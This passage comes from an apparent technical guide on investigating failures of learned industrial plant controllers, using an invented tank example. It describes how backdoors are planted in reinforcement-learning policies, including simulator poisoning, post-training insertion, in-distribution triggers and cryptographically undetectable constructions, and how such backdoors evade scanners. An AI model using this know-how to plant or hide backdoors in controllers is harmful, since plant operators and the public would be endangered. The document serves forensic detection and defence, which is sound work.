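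Daze leaves traces in a complete training log. After a triggered observation, the simulated plant sometimes stands still for a step and sometimes moves in a way that doesn't follow from the agent's command. In the MuJoCo tests, the agents spent between 0.19% and 2% of their training steps dazed, or roughly 4,000 to 40,000 steps in a run of two million. The share generally fell as the agents learned to obey, so a log that covers only the end of training would contain fewer dazed steps.

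Each of these oddities can have an innocent explanation. Engineers often add random disturbances to a simulator's observations and actions so that the policy will cope with real-world noise, a practice called domain randomization. Rathbun and colleagues remark that many of Daze's changes resemble it. Their depth camera, for example, returned zeros for part of the image when it faced a bright object. A simulator that imitated this fault would have a legitimate reason to produce damaged images, and a trigger could be mistaken for one of them. Large training runs may also use thousands of parallel simulations, which are hard to check for oddities by hand.

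Daze's random commands begin only when the agent has seen the trigger and failed to take the target action. This correlation should distinguish them from ordinary random disturbances, which do not depend on how the agent responded to a particular observation. Rathbun and colleagues leave a practical method of finding this pattern to future work, and recommend simulators whose code the owner can inspect (a later section covers how to check a suspect simulator).

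If the trigger were a real plant condition, Daze could look much like an unintentional simulator error. During training, the target action has no consequences because the simulator skips the step. The policy would have learned that cutting the condenser water on a hot afternoon does no harm, and it could have learned the same thing from a simulator that modeled the physics incorrectly.

### Changes made after training

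An attacker who gets hold of the finished policy can insert a backdoor without interfering with training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) presents InfrectroRL, which does this without any training, validation or test data. On six Atari games, it performed about as well as leading attacks that poison the training, and it evaded two leading defences.

After an attack of this kind, the data, reward and simulator would all pass inspection, and a retrained controller would probably behave well. The evidence would be a difference between the policy that training produced and the one running in the plant. Finding it requires a trustworthy copy of the original policy. But an engineer might have caused the difference by adjusting or compressing the policy to suit the plant's hardware.

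The same paper describes a second attack, TrojanentRL, which exploits flaws in a component of the learning system and survives full retraining, so it could mislead investigators in the opposite direction. If they replace the data, the reward and the simulator but retrain with the same compromised component, the dangerous action comes back, and they may conclude that the task is difficult or that the algorithm suits it badly.

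UNIDOOR can also insert a backdoor into a finished policy by training it further. Ma and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a policy from a sharing site, trains it briefly on poisoned data and uploads it again. On six simple control tasks, attack success averaged about 75%, compared with 87% when the poisoning was part of the original training. They attribute the drop to networks becoming harder to change as they train.

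They also tried to remove backdoors with additional clean training. On the task they describe, attack success gradually fell but did not reach zero. This matters for diagnosis, because a failure that becomes less frequent with more practice looks like undertraining. (Cryptographers have gone further and designed backdoors that no feasible inspection can find, which the section on inspecting networks takes up.)

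### Triggers that also occur in normal operation

An in-distribution trigger would not look suspicious when somebody noticed it, unlike an odd piece of foam or a patch on a screen. In the video game Breakout, for example, the trigger could be the ball arriving at a certain place with a certain speed and direction. The term comes from *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021).

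One test of this idea used a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. A river of lava crosses the grid, which also contains a line of three lava squares. In some layouts, the two join to form a cross or a T, which is the trigger. During training, once the agent saw this shape, it received a positive reward only for walking into the lava there. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 test episodes without the shape, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes when the shape was visible.

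The only alteration was a condition in the reward function. The lava, the agent's view and the rules of movement were all normal, so anybody who watched one of the failures would have seen an ordinary layout and an agent that could not cope with it. In a cooling plant, the equivalent might be a line of code that drops the penalty for overheating whenever a chiller is offline. A saboteur could have written that line, but so could an engineer who thought it unfair to penalise the policy for an outage it could not prevent.

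A trigger can also arise from the behaviour of several agents. Ashcraft and Karra used a chase in which four pursuers have to surround an evader. They retrained one pursuer to stop when it was one step from completing the circle, and that moment served as the trigger. The combined actions of several learned controllers in a plant might similarly produce a trigger condition without any single controller behaving strangely.

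Ashcraft and Karra suspect that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because most detection methods search for anomalies, but they did not test this. Their experiments in small artificial environments show that an agent can learn such a trigger, but not that the attack would work on a large plant with many sensors.

The proofs behind Daze and SleeperNets do not cover this case, because they assume that triggered and normal states are strictly separate. Without that separation, the controller gets conflicting rewards for the same action. Cutting the water is rewarded in poisoned steps, but in honest steps from the same state it overheats the building and lowers the score. *SleeperNets* notes that an attack can still succeed in practice if the triggered states are rare enough in normal training. Undertraining is also most likely in rare states, so the lack of honest experience that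 makes an accident plausible leaves little to counteract the poisoned training.

How often the state appears in the training data may be a clue. An agent has to practise a hidden behaviour to learn it, and Ashcraft and Karra found that a suitable balance between triggered and clean data was often critical. If a condition occurs at the plant once in a thousand days but appears in every tenth training episode, the difference needs an explanation. There may be a good one, since engineers who worry about a rare state also add extra practice for it. The reward they attached to that practice would then be worth checking.

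UNIDOOR's triggers fall somewhere between artificial patches and natural conditions. Ma and colleagues replaced one variable in the agent's observation with a fixed value and left the others alone. In a task that involves swinging a pendulum upright, one trigger set the speed of rotation to 8, the highest value the simulation allows. A reading like that in a plant log could pass for a rare state or for a saturated sensor, one stuck at the end of its range. (This is an inference; Ma and colleagues do not present their triggers as sensor faults.)

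A planted trigger looks more like a sensor fault than a real rare state, because a faulty sensor can produce one extreme value among normal ones, while in a real rare state several related readings would usually change together. Some of UNIDOOR's triggers would not look natural at all. One puts the cart in the pole-balancing task at position −4.8, although the task ends once the cart is more than 2.4 from the centre.

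Logs of normal operation are unlikely to expose a backdoor that has not yet fired. When Ma and colleagues compared clean and poisoned policies over 10,000 steps without the trigger, the two visited nearly the same range of states.

### When a backdoor fires with no attacker present

Sabotage is possible even if nobody had access to the plant when the controller failed, because an in-distribution trigger can occur by chance. Suppose the trigger is a combination of weather and equipment faults that arises on one day in a thousand. A plant that runs the poisoned policy for three years has a 67% chance of meeting it. Twenty plants running the policy for that long would meet it on about 22 days in total, on average. The failures would be scattered across sites and seasons, as they would be if the weakness were accidental.

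A backdoor can also respond to something its designer never intended. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, trained an agent to cross a grid with holes in it and reach a destination in the top right corner. The agent used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. If a coloured patch appeared for a single step, the agent headed for the attacker's destination in the top left corner instead, even after the patch had gone.

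The poisoned agent trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, it went to the attacker's destination although no patch had appeared, while a clean agent with the same network design went to the correct one. The published table gives the poisoned agent a success rate of zero over 1,000 trials, but the empty grid is the same every time, so the trials repeat one case and don't measure how often accidental activation happens.

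The agent's memory activity supports the view that the hidden behaviour had switched on. In earlier tests, certain memory cells shifted after the patch appeared and stayed shifted. On the empty grid, those cells moved out of their normal range at around step 24, even though there was no patch.

Yang and colleagues found other accidental activations, mostly in grids very different from the training grids. On a 27-by-27 grid with 27 holes and no patch, the poisoned agent reached the correct destination in 79.5% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. Some of the difference may be due to falls into holes, which are not reported separately from trips to the wrong corner.

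If a plant controller behaved like this, an operator would see it enter an unfamiliar state and do something dangerous, which is also what undertraining looks like. The state in the log would not be the attacker's trigger, so asking why a saboteur chose it would be pointless. One possible hint of a backdoor is that the agent on the empty grid travelled competently to the wrong place rather than wandering. A policy trained on the wrong reward could do that too, but then its clean copies should go to the same place.

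Attackers have a reason to prevent accidental activations, since each one might expose the backdoor. Yang and colleagues suggest penalising the agent during training whenever the hidden behaviour appears without its trigger. They expect this to also make the backdoor sometimes fail to activate when the real trigger appears.

A controller with memory can also fail some time after the trigger has disappeared. In the grid tests, the patch was visible for one step, and the agent behaved differently for the rest of the run. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could delay the change in behaviour until the agent faces an important decision, although they did not build such a backdoor. A log that starts a few minutes before the failure may therefore miss the trigger.

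## What can the plant's logs and tests of the controller show?

Investigators first need to exclude ordinary causes, such as a false sensor reading or an intruder's command. These causes leave evidence in the plant, which investigators can look for with three checks before they need any training records.

In an invented example, a tank collects hot process water, and a learned controller adjusts its outlet valve once a second. The tank is 5 metres tall with a floor area of 10 square metres. One night the level is 3.1 metres, 40 litres flow in each second, and the water is at 68°C. The valve moves from about a third open to fully open, and a basin downstream overflows.

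Cyber incidents in industrial plants are rarer than technical faults but usually start with similar symptoms, according to *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guide recommends that maintenance and security staff stay in contact from the first alarm, because a repair can destroy evidence. Many devices keep their logs only in memory, so an engineer who restarts one to get the plant running again may erase the record of the failure.

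### Does the running policy match the released file?

The quickest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Salfati and Pease recommend extracting the program files from the plant's controllers, hashing them and comparing the results with a secure repository prepared before the incident. For a learned controller, the comparison should cover both the network's parameters and the code around it. If an update switched the temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the tank's policy would receive 154 instead of 68 and might respond badly even though the network had not changed.

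If the plant's version of the controller differs from the one the supplier released, the cause could be an attack after training or an engineer's innocent adjustment. Investigators can run both versions on the same readings to see whether the difference matters. If only the plant's version opens the valve fully, the fault entered after release.

A match doesn't rule out a backdoor planted during training, because the backdoor would be in both copies. The file in storage may also differ from the copy in the controller's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. *Forensics in Industrial Control System* (Van Vliet, Kechadi and Le-Khac, 2016) describes a method for preserving this short-lived evidence from an embedded controller. A controller that retrains itself every night has no single released file, so its owner would need to keep a copy and a hash of each night's version.

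### Does the policy reproduce the logged command?

The next check is to replay the logged readings through the released policy and compare its commands with those in the log. Walkup, Etigowni and colleagues tested this method on a conventional controller in *Forensic Investigation of Industrial Control Systems Using Deterministic Replay*. They connected a real industrial controller to a simulated chemical reactor, recorded the network traffic, and ran the recorded inputs through a clean copy of the control program.

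During about ten minutes of normal operation, the replay differed noticeably from the log on 60 of roughly 40,000 entries, and only two of those differed by more than 10% of the variable's range. The researchers then replaced the controller's program with one that held the inlet valves open and the outlet valves shut until the simulated tank exploded. The attack also falsified the operator's display, but the replay still showed a large, lasting disagreement. Some outputs diverged late and others never did, because the malicious program happened to issue the same values as the original. A replay should therefore cover every output and the whole event.

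If the released policy leaves the tank's valve a third open when given the logged readings, the command to open it further probably came from another source, such as an operator, an intruder or another layer of the control system. The log may also be incomplete, or the plant may have been running a different version of the policy. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, investigators need the random numbers it used, or at least an estimate of how likely it was to choose the logged command.

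Walkup and colleagues' method needs a clean copy of the program, and they acknowledge that an attacker may have corrupted every saved copy. Poisoned training creates a similar problem because the released policy is itself a product of the attack. A successful replay therefore shows that the policy produced the command, but not that the policy is sound.

### Were the readings true?

A policy can also produce the logged command because it received false information. In another test, Walkup and colleagues compromised the operator's workstation so that it occasionally changed the target pressure. The controller responded correctly by opening a valve, which wasted raw material, and the replay matched the log exactly.

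They located the problem by tracing which inputs had affected the valve. This left three of the tens of thousands of log entries, and one of those three set the target pressure to zero. Tracing would help much less with a typical neural network, because nearly every input has some effect on every output. An investigator would instead have to change the readings and measure how much the command changed.

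To check whether the readings were true, investigators can compare them with independent instruments and with physical laws. Any water that enters the tank must either leave it or raise the level, so

AΔh = (q_in − q_out)Δt

where A is the floor area, Δh the change in level, q_in and q_out the flows in and out, and Δt the time. Suppose that for the ten minutes before the failure, the meters recorded 40 litres a second entering and 38 leaving. The extra 1,200 litres should have raised the level by 12 centimetres. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their errors could account for just under 5 centimetres of that, so a level gauge that did not move would need explaining.

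The balance does not identify the faulty instrument, and an intruder could satisfy it by altering several readings consistently. A second gauge that works on a different principle and has its own wiring is better evidence. The operators' logbook is also better evidence, and Salfati and Pease recommend it partly because it can show whether somebody moved a valve by hand.

As with the stuck flow meter in the first section, a false reading explains the failure only if it made the command reasonable. A gauge that wrongly showed the tank almost full would make draining it reasonable. A temperature error alone would not, because the policy should not drain a tank whose level is safe, whatever the temperature.

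Once all three checks pass, training becomes the main suspected cause, because the checks show that the released policy issued the command in response to true readings. Investigators who examine the training before that may spend months studying a policy that was not running, or trying to explain a command it never issued.

### What the plant has to record

Many plants do not keep enough data for these checks. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, found that security standards for industrial systems tell operators to preserve evidence but do not specify which data to capture. For a learned controller, the log should record the exact readings that entered the policy, the command it issued, the position the valve reached, and the policy version, with timestamps from synchronized clocks. Most false alarms in the replay experiment came from outputs that changed very quickly,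 because the replay was slightly out of step with the real controller. A valve that opens suddenly could cause a false alarm in the same way.

Policies with internal memory need a further record because some triggers unfold over several steps, as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) notes. In the simulated contests in *BACKDOORL* (2021), for example, one agent triggers a backdoor in its opponent by standing still, usually at the start of the match. If investigators began a replay after such a trigger with the policy's memory empty, the policy might well behave normally, and they could wrongly conclude that someone else had issued the command. To prevent this, the plant can log the memory's contents, or investigators can replay everything since the memory was last reset.

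Most plants store their measurements in a database called a historian, which often discards data to save space. A common method, swinging-door compression, keeps a new point only when the readings since the last stored point no longer lie close to a straight line. The historian later fills the gaps by joining the stored points. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined 21 measurements from an industrial plant and estimated that, for one of them, only about one point in 94 had been kept. They suggest that engineers can cautiously use data that keeps at least one point in three, and only five of the 21 measurements met that limit.

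Compression can interfere with the physical checks as well as the replay. Thornhill and colleagues found that it shifted average values, usually by a small fraction of the normal variation, but enough to produce a false sign of a leak in a mass balance. Compression can also distort the recorded size of a brief event. They detect it from the straight segments that make up reconstructed data. Within a segment, the change from one reading to the next is constant, so counting the points where it is constant gives an estimate of how much data the historian discarded.

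More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, a small study at Saudi Aramco that partly used artificial signals, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) compressed 1,000 temperature readings to 32 and 1,000 vibration readings to 331. They report that overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies. Compression removes the most points from smooth signals such as temperature, but a temperature reading may be part of the condition that set off the failure.

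Slow sampling loses data before compression begins. Control Global complains that plants still take readings every ten seconds and ignore changes smaller than 1%, out of habit. A one-second false reading would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in such a log. In the tank, a 1% threshold would be 5 centimetres, so an imbalance of two litres a second could last about four minutes without changing the recorded level. Faster logging is possible. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a historian at a physics laboratory that typically stores data every second.

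A separate, uncompressed log for the policy would need little storage. Fifty readings a second at four bytes each come to about 17 megabytes a day, or 6.3 gigabytes a year. Recording 256 numbers from the policy's internal memory every second would add about 32 gigabytes a year.

### Mapping the failing region

If all three checks pass, investigators can study the policy in a test rig, an isolated computer where they can feed it any readings they like. *Enhancing industrial control system forensics using replication-based digital twins* proposes a similar arrangement for conventional systems, because taking a working plant offline is often impractical. Investigators don't need a model of the plant to find out which command the policy issues for a set of readings, so errors in the training simulator matter only when investigators want to predict what the command would do.

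In the tank example, the investigators start from the readings at the moment of failure. They vary the level while holding the flow and temperature constant, then vary each of the other two in the same way. Suppose they find that the valve opens fully when the level is between 3.0 and 3.2 metres and is about a third open otherwise. Suppose it also opens fully only when the flow is between 38 and 42 litres a second, and only when the temperature is between 66 and 70°C.

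Varying one of the three readings at a time tests only three lines through the failing region, and the policy may respond differently when several readings change together. A grid with 100 values for each reading contains a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test quickly if the network is small. With fifty inputs, a full grid is impractical because even two values per input give about a million billion combinations. Investigators would then have to choose the readings that affect the command most and sample the others at random. If the policy has memory, each test also has to include the readings that came before the failure.

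Some of these combinations could never occur in the plant. For instance, the level cannot rise if no water is entering the tank. Investigators should mark the impossible states on the map but not delete them, because an attacker who can falsify a sensor might use one as a trigger.

Suppose the grid confirms that the tank's failing region is a small box, with a nearly constant command inside it and sensible commands on every side. The water balance doesn't explain this, since a level of 3.3 metres needs only slightly more outflow than 3.1 metres, and temperature hardly matters. The box looks suspicious, but it could have an innocent cause. Operators may have routinely flushed the tank to clean it at exactly that level, flow and temperature. If the controller learned from their logs and the cleaning wasn't labelled, it could have learned to open the valve under the same conditions. Old logbooks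 might show whether this happened, as might the training records, which a later section discusses.

### What the shape of the region suggests

The three explanations should tend to produce different maps. The table lists each one's predictions for the tank. They are inferences from how policies learn and how published backdoors work, and no known experiment has tested them against one another on the same controller.

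| Explanation | Shape of the failing region | Relation to the plant's physics | Command inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Irregular, extending into conditions that training rarely included | Follows the limits of the policy's experience | Varies, often drifting further from a safe value |
| Simulator error | Often broad, covering the conditions the simulator got wrong | Follows a physical limit or effect, such as how fast the basin drains | Changes smoothly and would be sensible in the simulated plant |
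| Planted backdoor | Limited in the readings that form the trigger, and almost unaffected by the rest | Need not follow any physical limit | Close to one fixed action |

The predictions for a backdoor are the best supported, though only indirectly. Ma and colleagues pair each trigger with one target action and, when actions are continuous, train the policy to get as close to that action as possible. Vyas and colleagues build a switch into the network and set its connections from all inputs outside the trigger to zero, so those inputs cannot affect the switch.

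The investigators could therefore test the tank's policy by keeping the level, flow and temperature inside the box while changing everything else the policy reads, including the level in the downstream basin. If the policy still opens the valve when the basin is already full, it is ignoring a reading that should matter. That would be consistent with a planted switch, but a policy might also ignore the basin if its reward never penalised an overflow.

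A planted region should also have some width, because real sensors are noisy. *BAFFLE* (2022) reports that adding random noise to the triggers made the agents' performance recover by only 0.6% on average across four tasks, so the backdoors still worked. A failure that disappears when one reading changes by less than the sensor's normal noise would be of little use to an attacker, so it is more likely to be an accidental flaw in the network.

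All of these patterns have exceptions. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) considers in-distribution triggers that require an extremely rare combination of conditions. An attacker could choose a combination close to a real physical limit, so the map would look like that of an accidental failure. The backdoor's action may also vary. *TrojanTO* (2025) reports that reliably linking a trigger to an action is inherently difficult when both the readings and the actions are continuous, so a poorly made backdoor might produce a patchy region.

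Accidents can also look planted. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, so an undertrained policy that outputs 130% in one state and 400% in another will issue the same command in both. Investigators should therefore examine the network's output from before the software limits it. If that output varies widely, the constant command is weak evidence of a fixed target. Simulator errors can also produce failures within a neat box of states, because engineers often store physical properties in tables, and a wrong entry could affect one small range of level, flow and temperature.

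The map is therefore better at suggesting what to test next than at identifying a culprit. (Scanners that look for backdoors inside the network are a separate kind of evidence, which the next section covers.)

### Searching for other failures

The policy's behaviour in other rare states may also help to explain the failure. If undertraining caused it, the policy would probably also give bad commands in other states that training neglected. A backdoor is more likely to leave one dangerous region in a policy that otherwise copes well with rare conditions.

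*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a way to look for these other failures. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the policy's surroundings in a simulator and chooses disturbances such as a surge of water or a failed pump. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, so it tends to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to an accident. Researchers have applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving.

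The search needs only enough access to the simulator to load a starting state, advance the simulation by one step, and check whether the run has ended or failed, according to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). In that study, the disturbances were changes to the images a controller received. For the tank, the equivalent would be small errors in the sensor readings. Investigators could run one search with those errors and another with physical events such as surges.

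The preference for likely failures is a drawback when looking for a backdoor. The search may keep returning to a fairly common accident and never reach a trigger that needs an unusual combination of readings. It also learns faster when some runs come closer to failure than others. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional reward term that ranks runs that do not fail. For the tank, the term could measure how close the basin came to overflowing. With a backdoor, the basin would probably not come closer to overflowing as the readings neared the trigger, so the search might find the trigger only by chance.

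That paper also uses critical states that domain experts have identified. Investigators of the tank could start searches from the logged failure, from other combinations that operators consider dangerous, and from ordinary conditions. If the valve opens wrongly in dozens of unrelated rare states, undertraining becomes more plausible. If it opens wrongly only inside the original box, a backdoor and the cleaning procedure both remain possible explanations.

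All of these searches depend on the simulator to recognise a failure. If the training simulator drains the basin too quickly, the controller could open the valve fully thousands of times during a search without the simulator ever recording an overflow. The investigators could use a simulator that a separate team built, or they could search for sudden, unexplained jumps in the valve command instead of overflows. Searching for jumps works without a simulator if the searches start from readings the plant logged on other days.

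## Can inspecting the trained network prove that a failure was planted?

Mapping the failing region requires only the policy's inputs and outputs, but investigators who have the network's file can also scan it for a hidden trigger. A scan can show that the network has a trigger-like weakness, but it can't prove on its own that someone planted the failure, because training can leave the same weakness by accident. Researchers have written many programs for this kind of search, usually called scanners. Most need no training records, which makes them appealing after an accident like the tank overflow.

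### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

Most of the theory comes from work on image classifiers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

They give two examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained classifier associated hats with cats, so it was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. Every altered training picture was still correctly labelled, and a cat in a hat is unusual but possible.

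The other example uses unaltered training data. Because of how tennis balls appear in ImageNet pictures, anyone can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball" by adding a small ball to an unrelated picture. The hat and the ball work the same way after training, and only the history of the training data distinguishes them.

The argument also applies to the tank, although Khaddaj and colleagues worked only with images. Suppose a saboteur adds false entries to the operating logs, showing the valve opening fully at a level of 3.1 metres, a flow of 40 litres a second and a temperature of 68°C. Those logs could be identical to the ones that the unlabelled cleaning described in the previous section would have left. If training then ran identically on both, it would produce networks with identical parameters, and no inspection could reveal whether the entries were false or came from a real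 cleaning. The investigators would need other evidence, such as a record of who added the entries.

### Feature strength

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues examine the ones that existing defences make. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design an attack that violates it. Other defences assume that every feature a model needs appears in more training examples than an attacker could alter. That seems particularly unsafe for a plant controller, whose correct response to a rare state may depend on a handful of training episodes.

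Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. They write g_φ(k) for the average output on examples with the feature when the training subset contained exactly k such examples, leaving out the one under test. (The output is a measure of how firmly the model gives the example's label.) The strength is the gain from one more example:

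s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it helps a model a lot with that breed. Adding a picture with grass in it changes very little.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature is reasonable for a successful attack. A model that has seen no poisoned examples should barely respond to the trigger, while one that has seen all of them responds strongly, so the trigger's strength must be high at some number of examples in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

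Khaddaj and colleagues tested a detector based on this idea against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models, then removed the most suspicious training examples and trained again. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 20% to 85% in the first attack and ended above 83% in all eight. One attack initially violated the assumption because it had poisoned so many examples that one more made no difference. The measured strength was about zero until the researchers used smaller subsets.

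This method needs the training data as well as the network, and few investigators could retrain a plant controller 100,000 times. The definition is still useful for thinking about the tank. If the policy learned to open the valve from log entries, whether false or genuine, more such entries should make it open the valve more firmly. If the policy was undertrained, more honest examples of that state should move the command towards a safe value. Feature strength might therefore separate an action that the data taught from one that the data neglected, but it would not show whether the lesson was malicious. (The next section covers tracing a failure to particular training samples.)

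### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reaches an even less encouraging result for some networks. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier and can then tell customers how to change a few digits of an application so that the bank approves it.

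Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, so no efficient test will find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. However, the construction is not designed to hide the checking component from someone who reads the network.

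The second construction survives even that inspection, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks. The classifier computes a set of random features and takes the sign of their weighted sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed. An attacker can draw them from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of telling this network from an honest one would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. That remains true if the inspector has every parameter and all the training data. (The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, which a later section on the records considers.)

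These theorems do not show that every backdoor in a plant controller is undetectable. They concern classifiers with two possible answers. The second construction also needs a network with one hidden layer of fixed random numbers, while reinforcement learning normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive such adjustment, but leave open whether the hidden version would. The theorems also require triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in normal data, which rules out both a hot afternoon with a chiller out of service and the box of ordinary levels, flows and temperatures in the tank example.

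Unlike the inspector in the theorems, an investigator may also have a log of the readings that triggered the backdoor, because it has already fired. In the second construction, the trigger is the secret added to a normal input, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on others. Investigators could in principle recover the secret by subtracting the true readings from the altered ones. They would need an independent record of the true readings and an exact log of the altered ones, since a plant historian that rounds or compresses its data could destroy the trigger.

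If the backdoor instead uses a signature trigger, replaying the logged readings exactly would reproduce the bad command, but changing the last digit of one reading could make the command normal again. Such a fragile failure would normally point to an accident, because sensor noise would spoil so exact a trigger, but an intruder can avoid that noise by writing numbers directly into the controller's input. A fragile failure is therefore worth investigating further if the readings appear forged. Both tests are inferences from the constructions, and no one is known to have tried them on a controller.

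### Natural backdoors in clean models

Undetectable backdoors are still mostly a theoretical concern, but natural backdoors cause problems for scanners in practice. The best evidence comes from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers train large numbers of image classifiers, poison half of them, and ask competitors to find the poisoned ones.

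Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One clean model had learned to recognise synthetic traffic signs, two of which were blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. A scanner called ABS correctly found a patch that made the model mistake the first sign for the second. The patch looked like the second sign's symbol, and nobody had planted it.

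The problem extends beyond artificial signs. Liu and colleagues also took a clean, publicly available bird classifier and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembled a junco's eye and beak. When they added it to pictures of hummingbirds, the classifier called 78% of them juncos.

A more thorough search produces more false alarms. The planted polygon triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that looks only for small patches will miss some of them. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. An investigator who suspects an in-distribution trigger in a controller faces a similar trade-off, because such a trigger may involve many readings and a wide range of values.

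### How EX-RAY separates the two

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger uses the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. If so, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. The junco patch would be natural by this standard, because beaks and eyes normally help to distinguish juncos from hummingbirds.

The comparison takes place in one of the network's hidden layers. Call the original class V and the class that the trigger produces T. EX-RAY searches for the smallest set of neurons, called a mask, that carries the difference between them. Copying the activity of those neurons from a T picture into a V picture must change the answer to T. Copying in the other direction must change a T picture's answer to V. If g is the part of the network up to the hidden layer, h is the rest, and M is the mask, the two conditions are:

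h(g(x_V)·(1 − M) + g(x_T)·M) = T

h(g(x_V)·M + g(x_T)·(1 − M)) = V

Both directions matter, because a trigger can change the answer by suppressing features of V as well as by adding features of T.

EX-RAY then computes a second mask, between ordinary V pictures and the same pictures with the trigger added. If the two masks overlap by more than a set proportion, it treats the trigger as natural. Otherwise, it swaps the masks and tests whether each works in place of the other.

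On the second-round models with polygon triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 poisoned models but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced these counts to 198 and 19. ABS alone flagged poisoned models about 2.3 times as often as clean ones, and the combination about 21 times as often. Across all the test sets, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives from ABS, but it also wrongly dismissed up to 30% of the real backdoors that ABS had found.

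This is a large improvement, but EX-RAY classifies triggers by what they consist of, which doesn't always show whether someone planted them. If an attacker built a trigger from real features of the target class, EX-RAY could dismiss it as natural. It could also label an accidental quirk as planted if the quirk appeared in a few training pictures but not in the small clean sample that EX-RAY uses. Liu and colleagues note that a natural backdoor between two very different classes may be a sign of unbalanced training data.

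### Why a valve has no pair of classes

EX-RAY would need substantial changes to work on a plant controller. An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, with labelled pictures for each. A controller can set a valve to any position from shut to fully open, so there is no ready-made set of "40% open" states to compare with a set of "45% open" states, and no obvious point at which a gradual change in the command becomes a different answer.

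Searching for a small trigger is also less informative in a controller than in an image classifier. It is at least suspicious if a tiny patch controls the answer in a picture with thousands of pixels, but in a controller with three important readings, each reading is supposed to have a large effect. For example, a scanner that looked for the smallest change that opens the tank's valve fully would quickly find that raising the level reading to 4.9 metres is enough. This isn't evidence of a backdoor, because the controller should open the valve when a 5-metre tank is nearly full.

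Investigators could try to compare states in which the policy has a good reason to open the valve fully with ordinary states in which it leaves the valve a third open. They could compute one mask between these two groups and another between the ordinary states and the failing ones. A large overlap between the masks would suggest that the failing states had set off the policy's normal response to a full tank. Little overlap would suggest a separate route through the network, which would fit a planted switch but also a cleaning procedure learned from old logs. No known study has tried this. The result would depend on how the investigators divided the states into groups, and they could not make the comparison if the policy never had a good reason to open the valve fully, because the first group would be empty.

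Even policies that choose from a short list of actions have proved difficult for these scanners. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested two image-classification scanners on such policies by treating each action as a class. Both performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that a scanner for policies has to account for the sequence of decisions.

### Scanners built for trained policies

BIRD searches for triggers using the policy's value function. An attacker who poisons the rewards also distorts this function, so it predicts a high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD looks for a change to the observations that maximizes the predicted reward. It then adds this change to every observation in a clean simulator and measures the reward the policy actually receives. If the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD reports a backdoor.

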